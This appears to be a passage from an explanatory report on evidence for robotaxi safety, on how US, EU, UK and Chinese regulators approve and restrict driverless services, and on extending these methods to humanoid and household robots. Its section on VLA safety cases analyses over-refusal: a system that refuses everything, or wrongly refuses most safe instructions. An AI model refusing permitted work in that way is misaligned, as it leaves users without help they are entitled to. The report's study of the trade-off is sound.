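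Engineers should run the old software through the same test first. If the faulty version passes, the test can't detect the fault, and a pass by the repaired version is no evidence that the repair worked. They should also keep some scenarios out of training, because a network can learn the examples it has seen without learning the rule. Repeated attempts make it more likely that a faulty version will pass by luck. A version with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 encounters has a 5% chance of passing the 3,000-encounter test, but if engineers try ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Using new scenarios for each attempt doesn't remove this problem, so engineers should run the final candidate through one more test that nobody has used before.

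The test must also cover side effects. Waymo's school-bus repair made its cars less likely to move out of the way, so the test should check that they still make room for a fire engine. The repair for closed lanes could make cars brake hard for stray cones on an open freeway, where a sudden stop is dangerous.

Road data can then confirm the result, since the cars record every stopped bus they encounter. Waymo could search those records for violations automatically and check the search against footage from school-bus cameras in cities such as Austin. For closed lanes, it could first send cars past construction sites with safety drivers at the wheel. This would take longer, because closures are rarer and many cars pass the same one. The eight incidents that began on 1 October came about three months after the first cars had returned to freeways, so a summer without incidents would have been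 weak evidence that the June repair had worked.

Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before it can resume freeway service in California. The conditions, as described in *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, don't specify a failure rate or a number of encounters. Waymo could supply both figures, along with the number of times the old software failed the same test.

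## Who can permit, restrict or stop a robotaxi service?

California can keep Waymo's driverless cars off its freeways until the company convinces the state they are safe there. Yet no federal agency had to approve how the cars drive before they carried passengers. The US government sets standards for vehicle equipment and acts on defects after launch, while some states issue permits for driverless services. Britain, the European Union and China rely more on approval before launch.

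### Federal rules before launch

US carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover areas such as brakes, lights and crash protection, but not how well an ADS drives. NHTSA doesn't approve a model before it goes on sale. It can test vehicles afterwards or ask for the data behind a certification, as it has done with Tesla's Cybercab.

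Most robotaxis are ordinary cars with a steering wheel and pedals, so they meet these standards easily. A car without manual controls may not meet them, because some were written for cars with a human driver. Its maker must then redesign it or apply for an exemption. A general exemption covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year, and the applicant usually has to show that the car is as safe overall as one that complies.

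In 2026 NHTSA began trying to remove some of these obstacles. On 25 June it proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. The change would apply only to vehicles built exclusively for autonomous driving, such as the Cybercab and Zoox's cars (Popa (2026), *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles*). In July the agency's head said it would "absolutely" consider ending the steering wheel requirement too (Claims Journal's *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels* (2026)). An October proposal covers other equipment for such vehicles, including cyan lights, according to Carter's *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes* (2026).

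These proposals concern what a car must have on board. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the government is also working on requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. NHTSA eventually wants to define the driving skills an ADS needs and a repeatable test for each. It had scheduled the first step, a request for public comment, for October 2026. A proposed rule and a final rule would have to follow, so a binding federal driving test is probably years away.

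Congress could move faster, but its bills are at an early stage. In July 2026 Representative Kevin Mullin, who had already introduced the AV Safety Data Act, introduced a bill to standardise what companies must do when their cars meet emergency crews (Maxwell, 2026, *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies*).

### California's two permits

In California, a robotaxi company needs permission from two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may drive on public roads. A commercial passenger service also needs authorization from the California Public Utilities Commission, as California DMV (2021) explained when it issued deployment permits to Cruise and Waymo.

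The second approval can take months. After the DMV allowed Waymo to operate in a much larger area, the company still needed the California Public Utilities Commission's approval to open in San Diego, CBS News reported. Waymo filed its *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) with the Commission on 28 January. The Commission approved it on 14 August, along with an updated passenger safety plan for the larger area and a new vehicle, according to its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). Those six and a half months include the time Waymo took to file a supplement.

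California adopted new DMV rules in April 2026. According to Mishra (2026), companies must test first with a safety driver and then without one, driving at least 50,000 miles in each phase, before they apply to deploy light vehicles. The California State Assembly paper reports that 36 companies have a permit to test with a driver, but only six have received one to test without a driver.

The mileage requirement is far too low to establish safety. At Waymo's benchmark for human drivers of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, an average driver would have an 83% chance of covering 50,000 miles without one. A system five times as dangerous would still have a 39% chance. The test miles can expose a badly flawed system, but the DMV needs other evidence to identify a moderately unsafe one.

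Much of that evidence is in the safety case. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires an applicant to address functional safety, the safety of the intended function, AI safety, cybersecurity and operational safety, in line with relevant standards. The DMV approves the application if the company has tested the system enough to satisfy the department that it doesn't pose an unreasonable risk. But the company has to submit only a "comprehensive description" of its safety case and a description of the evidence. The DMV can ask for more and consult outside experts, so the depth of the review depends largely on what DMV staff think to ask.

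The company's duty to provide information continues after launch:

| When | What the DMV receives |
|---|---|
| Before the first deployment | description of the safety case, test mileage, and a year of reports on crashes, certain braking events and stuck cars |
| Before adding a new area, type of road or vehicle model | updated description of the safety case, with at least 25,000 test miles |
| Every quarter | miles driven by each vehicle, and a report on stuck cars |
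| After a crash | the full federal crash report, by the federal deadline |
| After a police officer issues a notice of a traffic violation | the notice, within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it for priority review |
| On request | details of an incident, which can include video, software version, causes and repairs |

Since July 2026, police officers have been able to issue notices for violations, including ones that don't cause a crash, such as passing a stopped school bus.

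The rules also address some of the failures in the San Francisco power cut. Since July, applicants have had to certify that staff will answer a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds. During the power cut, a dispatcher waited 53 minutes. Emergency officials can also send a message marking an area as off limits, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or stay out.

A city has no veto under these rules. The company only has to notify local authorities of its launch date, hours and roads.

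Texas, where Tesla and Waymo both operate, requires less. A 2025 state law requires companies to get state authorization for commercial driverless service, which they do mainly by certifying that their vehicles can, among other things, obey traffic law and stop safely if the system fails. The state can suspend an authorization if the vehicles endanger the public.

### Approval first: Britain, the EU and the UN

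Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, nobody can use a vehicle as self-driving until the government authorises it. The vehicle must be able to drive itself "safely" and "legally". The Act defines "safely" as to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" as with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence. A car that rarely crashes but often breaks traffic law could therefore fail. The government must also write safety principles that aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is a more demanding standard than the average driver.

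A company must take legal responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, and a licensed operator must oversee journeys when nobody on board is in charge. The Act makes it a crime for these companies to give regulators false or misleading safety information. It leaves most details about evidence to later regulations. The Law Commissions, the official law reform bodies whose review led to the Act, recommended that applicants submit a safety case.

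The main authorisation scheme is not yet in force. In 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. It also aimed to allow small pilots of driverless passenger services from spring 2026 under a separate permit, which for a taxi-like service requires the consent of the local taxi licensing authority. London, unlike San Francisco, can therefore refuse a robotaxi service through its transport authority.

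Under EU Regulation 2022/1426, in force since 2022, a national approval authority audits the manufacturer's safety management system, assesses its safety argument and has the vehicle tested on tracks and public roads. The manufacturer must also report safety problems after launch. As adopted, the regulation applies to small series, which for cars means at most 1,500 of each type a year. Even after a vehicle is approved, national or local authorities decide whether a service can run in a particular city.

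The regulation suggests one numerical target, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. By the rule of three, a fleet would need about 30 million hours without a death to demonstrate that rate. At an average of 25 mph, that is 750 million miles, nearly three times what Waymo had driven by the end of June 2026. An approval authority can't check this target against road results before launch, so it has to judge whether the manufacturer's predictions are credible.

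The United Nations body that writes international vehicle rules has drafted a broader ADS regulation. It combines a safety case, an audited safety management system, tests and in-service monitoring. A UN working party endorsed the draft in January 2026 and sent it for a vote in June. If adopted then, it would take effect in about January 2027 at the earliest. UN Regulation 157 is already in force, but it covers Level 3 systems, not robotaxis.

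### China's standards and city permits

China divides the decision between national ministries and cities. Mandatory national standards on cybersecurity, software updates and data recorders for automated driving began applying to new vehicle types in January 2026. They require a company to control and record its updates, but meeting them doesn't show that the software drives safely. The industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard for the safety of automated driving systems in early 2026.

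In China, cities decide where robotaxis may operate and when a company may remove the safety driver. They generally issue permits in stages, from road tests to trial services and then paid rides. The transport ministry's 2023 guidelines let a fully driverless taxi use a remote safety operator if the city consents, but each operator may supervise no more than three cars. Waymo had about 43 cars for each remote assistant on duty in February. Waymo's assistants only answer requests, so the jobs aren't equivalent, but the Chinese limit would make it much harder for a rise in requests to overwhelm the staff.

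A city can also withhold or withdraw its permission. Apollo Go suspended its commercial rides in Wuhan after the March 2026 stoppage, but the suspension is evidence of strict regulation only if an authority ordered it.

### How California closed its freeways to Waymo

NHTSA's main tool after launch is the recall. It can investigate a suspected defect, demand information and order a recall, though companies usually file one themselves first. The process can be slow. NHTSA began investigating Waymo's school-bus violations in October 2025, and more than a year later it was still deciding whether the repair had worked, while the cars kept driving.

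California's DMV can act much faster. It normally has to give 30 days' written notice before it restricts, suspends or revokes a permit, but it can act immediately in some cases, including when a deployment poses an "imminent hazard". On 5 November 2026, three Waymos entered a closure on Route 101, and the next day another tried to get around the highway patrol. The DMV issued an order on the "imminent hazard" ground on 11 November. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the order became public on 17 November.

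A DMV spokesman told KQED that the agency found an imminent hazard because Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones with workers in them. Two provisions of the state's deployment rules fit this finding. One allows the DMV to restrict a permit at once, for example by excluding a type of road, and the other also allows it to suspend or revoke the permit. The DMV did not name either provision in its published statement, but the choice makes little practical difference here because both provide for lifting a restriction once the company has addressed the problem.

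The order bars Waymo from carrying passengers or testing without a driver on any California freeway. It can still operate on surface streets, and it continues to test on freeways with specialists at the wheel, Potter reports. This lets it collect evidence for its return without relying on the driverless system to protect construction workers. The order applies only in California, but Waymo also stopped driverless freeway trips in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the other areas where it offered them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

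To have the ban lifted, Waymo must show that it has taken effective corrective action. According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, its evidence must cover construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within the ODD. A repair that only keeps the cars out of coned-off lanes may therefore not be enough. The DMV has given no timetable. Kenney (2026) reports in *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* that the ban was still in place on 25 November.

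Waymo can also challenge the order, but the rules favour the DMV. A company has five days to request a hearing, which must take place within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force throughout, and the DMV's director or one of its employees makes the decision. In its public statement, Waymo mentions working with the DMV but not challenging the order.

The DMV could probably have gone further and taken every recalled Waymo car in California off all public roads. Its rules let it immediately suspend vehicles under an open federal recall of their driving system, and Waymo's closed-lane recall apparently covers its whole driverless fleet and still has no remedy. The narrower ban makes more sense because the fault arises on freeways and the cars have a good record on city streets.

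### One software update in two systems

In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how its cars predict other road users' intentions, and some of the cars began driving past stopped school buses. A company could plan a similar update for cars already in service without changing the vehicles, roads, speeds or operating hours.

In California the company can release the update after its own internal review. The DMV's rules list seven changes that need prior approval, including a new type of road and an increase of more than 15 mph in top speed. Retraining the software isn't one of them. NHTSA doesn't approve updates either. Regulators might first learn of a problem from a crash report, a police notice or a complaint.

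In the EU, the company must have an audited process for managing updates and must determine whether each update affects an approved system. This one would, because it changes how the ADS drives. The approval authority, or a testing organisation working for it, would examine the revised documents and could demand new tests. The company could not release the update until the authority had extended the approval.

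| Evidence or decision | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Company's test results for the update | company only, unless the DMV asks | company, then the approval authority for whatever supports the revised approval |
| New tests by outsiders | not required | at the authority's discretion |
| Whether the update needs approval | settled by the list of seven changes | company judges first, under an audited process |
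| Final decision to release | company | company, once the authority has agreed |
| Problems after release | DMV and NHTSA | approval authority |

An examiner might still have missed the school-bus fault, which arose when the new predictions interacted with an older feature for clearing the way. If the company's tests didn't include a car waiting for a stopped bus, its documents would have looked reassuring. An examiner would have been more likely to find the fault by asking which features used the predictions, or by running scenarios the company hadn't seen. The EU system lets examiners do this, but its value depends on their skill.

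The European system also relies on the company's honesty and judgement, because a company that wrongly decides an update doesn't affect the approval may never send it for review. Auditors can check a sample of past decisions, but usually only after the updates are in use on the road.

### Is it better to approve first or correct later?

The best argument for the American approach is that some dangers appear only in use. Waymo has driven more than 270 million rider-only miles, and outsiders have learned far more about its safety from those miles than they could have from any application. If regulators had required proof of a low death rate before launch, the company could not have collected the miles needed to provide it. A slow approval process would also delay repairs that companies can otherwise release quickly, leaving known faults on the road for longer.

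The argument for prior approval is that the public shouldn't have to discover the faults. Parents in Austin never agreed to help test a software release. A company also gains revenue from an early launch while other people bear part of the risk, so it may be too ready to accept that risk. An independent examiner may know less about the software but doesn't have the same incentive.

How these arguments balance depends on how good the review is and how long it takes. Suppose a share *q* of updates is defective, and each defective one would cause *h* extra injury crashes before the company withdrew it. The other updates each prevent *b* injury crashes a week. If a review takes *d* weeks and catches a share *c* of the defective updates, it prevents more injury crashes than it causes when

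*qch* > (1 − *q*)*bd*

Waymo's fleet drives about 4 million miles a week and has about 2.7 injury crashes in that time, so an update that prevented 2% of them would avoid about 0.05 a week. Suppose that one update in 20 is defective and would cause ten extra injury crashes, and that a six-week review catches half of the defective updates. The review then prevents 0.25 injury crashes per update on average, but the delay allows about 0.3 that the update would have prevented. If the review took two weeks and caught just as many defective updates, the delay would allow only about 0.1, and the review would be worthwhile. If the two-week review caught only a tenth of them, it would prevent just 0.05 and do more harm than good.

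These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out crash severity. A rare defect that could kill several people would justify a longer review. But a regulator that can't find defects gains little from the power to approve updates.

Regulators may not have enough capacity to examine safety cases thoroughly. California's DMV charges $3,275 to process a deployment application, which would pay for about 33 hours of work at an assumed cost of $100 an hour. Aurora's safety case for driverless trucks has almost 500 claims, so a reviewer with 33 hours would have about four minutes for each. The DMV may have other funding and spend much longer, but the fee alone couldn't pay for a serious examination. Outside experts could help, although many also work for the industry.

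The DMV can ask which software version was running during an incident, but the deployment rules require only total mileage for each vehicle, not mileage by version. The DMV could therefore count the incidents under a new release but not calculate their rate. Its reporting template may require more detail than the rules do. If not, adding the software version and type of road would be an easy improvement, since companies already have both.

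Regulators can also set different rules for different kinds of change. A company should be able to close a road to its cars, reduce their speed or withdraw a release immediately, because waiting for permission would prolong the danger. For an update that changes how the cars behave around children, emergency crews or road workers, a regulator could require a short review that includes its own test scenarios, which the company hasn't seen, followed by a limited release. The company could still send an urgent repair to the fleet at once if it kept the cars away from the hazard until the review was finished.

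## What carries over to other robots that learn?

Researchers can compare Waymo's cars with human drivers because Waymo counts its driverless miles, the police record human crashes, and a federal order requires self-driving companies to report their crashes. Three other conditions limited the danger while that evidence accumulated. The cars drove only within a stated operational design domain (ODD), they could usually stop when something went wrong, and Waymo could open one area at a time. Other robots that learn meet some of these conditions, but a humanoid robot in a private home meets few.

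### Six conditions and four kinds of robot

| Condition | Driverless trucks | Pavement delivery robots | Factory humanoids | Household humanoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of exposure | miles | miles and road crossings | repetitions of a task | no single unit |
| Human record | police reports on truck crashes | very little | workplace injury records | hardly any for each task |
| Bounded ODD | chosen routes | mapped pavements | a marked-off work area | rooms are easy to list, tasks are not |
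| Compulsory reports | yes, on US public roads | probably not on pavements | serious workplace injuries | general product-safety rules only |
| Stopping as a fallback | harder on freeways | usually, but not in a crossing | only if the robot keeps its balance | depends on what or whom it is holding |
| Staged release | route by route | district by district | one work area at a time | home by home, but homes differ |

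Driverless trucks are the learning robots most like robotaxis. But their safety has to be compared with that of human-driven trucks on the same freeways, so Waymo's results on city streets are little help. A truck that stops in a freeway lane also endangers the traffic behind it, so it needs a way to pull off the road.

A delivery robot can do much less damage in a collision than a car. At 1.5 m/s, a 40-kg robot has about 45 joules of kinetic energy, while a two-tonne car at 30 mph has about 180,000. Much of the harm the robot can do, such as forcing a wheelchair user into the road, would not show up in a crash rate, so the company would also need to count how often its robots block the way.

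In a factory, the employer can keep the public out and give the robot one job. A humanoid that moves a part every 30 seconds completes 3,000 repetitions in 25 hours, enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 if none fails. But the repetitions all test nearly the same situation, so the result wouldn't apply to a different part or a wet floor.

Companies sold about 7,000 full-size humanoids in 2025, according to industry figures in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Most current uses are specialised, and many need a person to operate the robot remotely. A good record with a remote operator has the same weakness as a Level 2 driving record, because both partly reflect the human's performance.

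### Why a humanoid can't simply switch off

The emergency stop on an ordinary factory machine cuts the power, but a walking humanoid would fall over if its power were cut. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "fail-passive gap". The robot is safe only while its software keeps it balanced, so the emergency stop depends on software that may itself have failed.

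The researchers, who work at Siemens, measured the problem with a small humanoid in a work area of 3 by 1.5 metres. When somebody crosses a curtain of light beams on the open side, a safety controller sends a wireless command to stop. Detecting the person and sending the command takes at most about 0.1 seconds in normal operation, and engineers can assess this stage with established methods. The robot then needs up to another second to receive the command and come to a balanced halt. This second stage accounts for over 90% of the delay, and nobody can yet certify it.

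Siemens calculates that a conventional emergency stop, which cuts power through two monitored switches, fails dangerously about once in 136 million hours. Ding and colleagues have no such figure for the humanoid. They broke the connection in various ways in 12 trials, and each time the robot came to a stable standstill within 1.3 seconds. That is encouraging, but a robot that fell in 22% of such stops would still have a 5% chance of passing all 12 trials.

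The delay also determines how far away people must stay. The standard formula for placing a light curtain is

*S* = *KT* + *C*

where *K* is a person's approach speed, *T* is the time the machine takes to stop, and *C* is an allowance for how far somebody can reach in before the curtain detects them. With *K* at 1.6 m/s and *T* at 1.1 seconds, the first term alone is about 1.8 metres, which is more than the width of the work area. The robot may also be walking towards the person, which increases the distance needed.

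Stopping a legged robot harder can tip it over. If one foot is in the air, the robot usually has to complete the step before it can stand still. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts whether the robot can still stop safely, so that it can act before a safe stop becomes impossible. Ding and colleagues point out that the prediction is a probability, not a guarantee. A robot with a wide wheeled base that stays upright without power would avoid much of the problem, but it couldn't climb stairs.

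### A hot drink and a frail person

Suppose a two-legged robot makes tea for a woman who lives alone and is unsteady on her feet. It carries the cup to her chair and later helps her stand up. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example, in which a robot has to carry a hot drink past a person or a dog.

Hours of operation could replace miles for other robots, but an hourly injury rate combines activities with very different risks. Suppose a robot causes one injury per 100,000 hours, and all its injuries happen while it helps someone stand, which takes up 2% of its time. Its injury rate during that activity is one per 2,000 hours. A robot that mostly folded laundry would have a lower overall rate even if it handled people no more safely. The manufacturer should therefore count how many times the robot does each risky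 activity, such as carrying a drink or helping someone stand.

A human baseline is harder to find for a robot that carries tea than for a robotaxi. Hospitals treat scalds, but nobody counts the cups of tea people carry, so there is no human scald rate per cup. It is also unclear which human to compare the robot with. A trained carer would set a high standard, but if nobody else is there, the realistic alternative may be a woman with shaking hands carrying her own cup.

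A controlled trial could supply the baseline for falls. If frail people had an injurious fall once every two years and the robot reduced that rate by 20% (both figures are invented), a one-year trial would need about 560 homes with the robot and 560 without to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. It would need more homes if the same people fell repeatedly. The trial would count every fall, including those that happened when the robot was in another room, so it would measure whether the woman was safer overall. Serious scalds are probably rarer, so they would need a larger trial.

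A robotaxi should never touch a pedestrian, and its validation layer can reject any path on which it would. The household robot has to take the woman's arm, so it needs limits on where and how hard it holds her. Even a simple force limit can be dangerous. If she weighs 60 kg and her knees give way, the robot must supply about 200 newtons to support a third of her weight. A limit of 100 newtons would help prevent bruises but might let her fall.

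Stopping suddenly can also scald her. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment in which a fixed robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, and the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. When the controller accounted for the liquid's motion, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop and the water tilted by only 5.3 degrees. For a robot walking at 1 m/s and slowing steadily, the extra time would add about 7 cm to the stopping distance. The robot would need to register that the cup was full and start slowing earlier.

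Cancelling the task doesn't remove the danger either. If the woman calls for help while the robot is carrying her tea, it still has to put the cup down safely before it takes her arm. If its power fails while it is still holding the cup, it could drop the tea and fall on her.

### A first safety claim

The manufacturer could begin with a claim narrow enough to test. For example, it might claim that the robot creates no unreasonable risk of scalds or falls when it carries one lidded drink at a time over level floors, in a home that an installer has inspected, for one adult who can stand with light support. The robot would never hold a drink while helping her up. The lid and that rule reduce the risk without requiring the robot to understand the situation better.

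| Sub-claim | Evidence needed | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The robot notices people and pets in its way | trials in unfamiliar homes, in poor light and among clutter | the trials included nobody lying on the floor |
| It doesn't spill a drink on anyone | trials with water and a padded moving obstacle, varying the load, floor grip and clearance | the obstacle always approached from the front |
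| It supports the woman without hurting or dropping her | trials with a dummy that measures force, then volunteers, then patients with a therapist present | patients move differently from volunteers |
| After a fault, it settles without falling on her | faults triggered at every stage of a step, with and without a load | the fallback needs the computer that has failed |
| These claims remain true after an update | the same tests on each release, and monitoring in homes | a new gripper or task changes the risk |

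The spill test is based on one that Tsai and colleagues propose. They would vary the conditions to find when a safe recovery is possible, then let the robot choose when to act. The robot can pass without delivering the drink, as long as it ends in a stable state and hurts nobody.

Suppose the manufacturer wants to show that the robot scalds somebody less than once per million drinks. By the rule of three, the manufacturer needs about 3 million drinks without a scald. A thousand homes with six drinks a day each would take 500 days to reach that number.

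It might try to save time by estimating the spill rate and the share of spills that scald somebody, then multiplying the two. If 30,000 test runs produce no spill, the spill rate is probably below 1 in 10,000. If one spill in 100 would scald somebody, the limit is one scald per million drinks. But spills may be most likely when somebody steps in front of the robot and it has to brake hard. If half of all spills scalded somebody, the limit would be one scald per 20,000 drinks, 50 times the target.

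### What the standards cover

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) describes the new edition's clearer operating modes, continuous monitoring of speed limits, and software limits on where a robot may move. These would all be useful on a humanoid, but the standard assumes that a robot becomes safe when it stops or loses power.

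A household robot falls under a different standard, ISO 13482. The current edition (ISO, 2014) covers mobile servants, robots that physically assist people, and robots that carry them. A new edition, now in final draft, considers the conditions for physical contact between people and service robots, according to ISO. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), the technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee objects that the update doesn't set limits or propose test methods suited to the complexities of people and robots working together. A manufacturer would therefore still have to decide how firmly a robot may hold a person and how to test its grip.

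ISO is drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that need active control to stay upright. It is at the committee draft stage, an early version that experts are still reviewing. It covers only workplaces that restrict public access, so it will not apply to the robot in the woman's home. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. In January, BSI published a separate draft, *BS EN IEC 63682 Robots for household and similar use* (2026).

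The EU's new Machinery Regulation takes effect on 20 January 2027, before most of the standards work on humanoid and legged robots will be finished. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) summarises a September guide that examined five relevant ISO texts, none of which had been published. The rules that apply depend on what the robot does and where, so the same machine may need different evidence for a factory and a home. China's industry ministry has proposed at least 100 humanoid standards by 2028, including methods for testing and grading robots, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

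### What tests of robot foundation models have found

A robot foundation model is a large neural network that can support many tasks. One common kind is the vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes in camera images and a written or spoken instruction and produces movements. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes physical safety, which concerns hazards such as collisions and excessive force, from semantic safety, which depends on what objects are and how people use them. For example, a robot could start a fire by placing a blanket on a heater, without hitting anything or using too much force.

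*HazardArena* (2026) evaluates the semantic safety of vision-language-action (VLA) models, and *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) examines the gap between completing a task and completing it safely.

Experiments on real robots show that some safeguards work, within limits. Tsai and colleagues describe a filter that made a robot arm move differently when it carried a cup of water instead of a dry sponge. The same filter stopped a robot from putting a metal cup in a microwave. Another system, CORE, uses camera images to work out where a robot shouldn't go. In 30 trials on a four-legged robot, it reliably enforced correct boundaries, and its remaining failures came from errors in interpreting the scene or placing the boundary. Robotaxis can fail in the same way when a validation layer relies on an object list that omits a cyclist.

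Tsai and colleagues also propose tests in which the robot's task stays the same but a hidden danger changes. In one, a robot has to move a lamp whose cord may be caught around a glass jug. In another, it has to wipe a pale chair with a folded cloth that someone may not have rinsed clean of paint. The cloth looks the same either way, so the robot has to check it or remember whether it was rinsed. Driving can require memory too, as in the collision that led Waymo to recall its cars over police hand signals.

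The score also matters. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, recommend a safe-success rate:

safe-success rate = tasks completed without an unacceptable violation / all trials

The safe-success rate is a better measure than the number of completed tasks, but it can still rank the more dangerous robot higher. Suppose robot A delivers 950 of 1,000 drinks and spills on somebody in 40 of those deliveries, while robot B delivers 900 and spills on somebody in 2. Robot A has a safe-success rate of 91.0% and robot B has 89.8%, although A spilled on people 20 times as often. Yang and colleagues therefore want developers to report unsafe successes, safe failures and unsafe failures separately, along with how severe each violation was.

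### Safety cases for robots that take instructions

A robotaxi passenger chooses the destination but doesn't tell the car when to overtake. A VLA model may accept such instructions, so its safety case has to cover what people ask it to do. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) offer two reusable arguments, one that the system rejects dangerous instructions and one that it accepts safe ones. They begin with a hazard analysis of nine situations, such as reversing and changing lanes, and work out what a safe or dangerous instruction would lead to in each.

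The second argument is necessary because a system that refused everything would satisfy the first. Refusals can also lose their effect if too many are mistaken. Suppose, for example, that one instruction in 1,000 is dangerous, and the system refuses 99% of dangerous instructions and 2% of safe ones. About 95% of its refusals would then be mistakes, and users would soon look for ways around them.

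Yu and colleagues applied their method to SimLingo, a driving model that runs in a simulator. The example shows how to organise such a safety case, but not that a commercial vehicle would be safe. Household instructions are also much more varied than the nine driving situations.

Tsai and colleagues also ask who may change a safety rule. If the woman's daughter tells the robot never to carry hot drinks near a visiting toddler, a guest who asks for tea shouldn't be able to cancel that rule. The researchers propose giving the model its safety rules through a separate input and having another component check who is allowed to change them. They haven't yet shown that this separation would hold after retraining or under conflicting instructions.

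Yang and colleagues also propose six levels of trustworthiness for robots:

| Level | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| T0 | no claim of trustworthiness |
| T1 | narrow, mostly predefined behaviour under constant supervision |
| T2 | selected skills, with a person ready to take over |
| T3 | a complete task under stated conditions, including asking for help in time |
| T4 | several tasks, including handling foreseeable failures without immediate human help |
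| T5 | a claim that the company keeps valid as the robot, its tasks and its surroundings change |

A level applies to a particular robot doing particular tasks in a particular place, and the weakest safety-critical part of the evidence limits how high it can be. If the frail woman is alone with the household robot, it needs evidence at level T4 even though its list of tasks is short, because she can't catch it or take over its controls. But the scheme sets no numerical thresholds, so two assessors could reasonably give the same robot different levels. Yang and colleagues say standards for each field would have to supply the numbers.

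### Do open-ended tasks break the method?

Yang and colleagues think much of the robotaxi method can be adapted. A robot's ODD would have to include its tasks, tools, loads and permitted kinds of contact as well as its surroundings. The manufacturer could then test it in scenarios, release it in stages and monitor it in use, much as Waymo does. In his 2025 book *Embodied AI Safety*, Philip Koopman also draws on experience with automated vehicles, and argues that engineers need to rethink safety engineering for AI in physical systems. His threshold for cars is that they must not put substantial extra risk on any identifiable group, which seems especially important for robots that work with frail people.

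Homes have some advantages for testing. A manufacturer can build a test flat, use water instead of hot tea, and hold back one skill without withdrawing the whole robot. Many household actions are also slow and frequent, so a small fleet could collect thousands of examples of each within weeks.

Sinha and colleagues are more doubtful that older methods will work. Engineers can define a collision mathematically, but they can't list every common-sense rule a robot might need in a home. A safeguard that protected the robot in all its tasks would need an understanding nearly as broad as the robot's own, so it might make the same mistakes.

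Approving tasks one at a time doesn't fully solve this, because tasks interact. Cleaning a floor with bleach and cleaning it with ammonia may each be approved, but mixing the two produces toxic gas. With 50 approved tasks, there are 2,450 possible sequences of two different tasks and 117,600 of three.

Driving also has far too many situations to test, but researchers could still measure how often robotaxis crash. The more serious difficulty is that a household robot's tasks may change as people find new uses for it. Waymo's cars meet unfamiliar scenes, but their task stays the same. If a household robot carries drinks in its first year and bathes people in its second, the first year's injury rate is almost useless for predicting the second year's. The robotaxi method should therefore work best for robots with a short, stable list of tasks. A manufacturer that promises a robot for any task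 can't meet the same standard of evidence unless the robot refuses untested tasks.

People also disagree about where the evidence should come from. Sinha and colleagues say that a safety case for a general-purpose robot must rely on offline evaluation, including simulation and limited hardware trials, because real-world testing is dangerous, slow and expensive. Waymo says that nothing can replace fully autonomous experience, because it reveals situations that simulation and supervision can hide. Both points are reasonable, and together they suggest starting where a mistake is least likely to hurt somebody. The woman's robot could carry lidded cold drinks in a care home with staff nearby before it carried hot ones in her kitchen.

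Manufacturers may deploy humanoids before this dispute is settled. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* that humanoids could start working outside safety fences within 18 months. Erikk Cass of iMerit, a company that supplies AI training data, estimates that humanoid makers are about a decade behind self-driving companies in building systems to learn from failures. iMerit has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the published standards and test results also suggest the field is at an early stage.

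### Lessons with evidence and proposals without it

Several robotaxi lessons rest on events in service, so makers of other robots have good reason to act on them now.

| Lesson | Evidence from robotaxis | How it could apply in homes |
|---|---|---|
| Publish exposure with injuries | outsiders could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo | report drinks carried and people helped up, by software version |
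| Count dangerous behaviour that hurts nobody | school-bus violations left Waymo's injury figures unchanged | report spills, dropped objects and excessive grip |
| Test repairs on many varied encounters | cars entered closed lanes again after a repair | repeat the failed task in unfamiliar homes |
| Test the support staff under load | a power cut overwhelmed Waymo's assistants | simulate calls from hundreds of homes at once |

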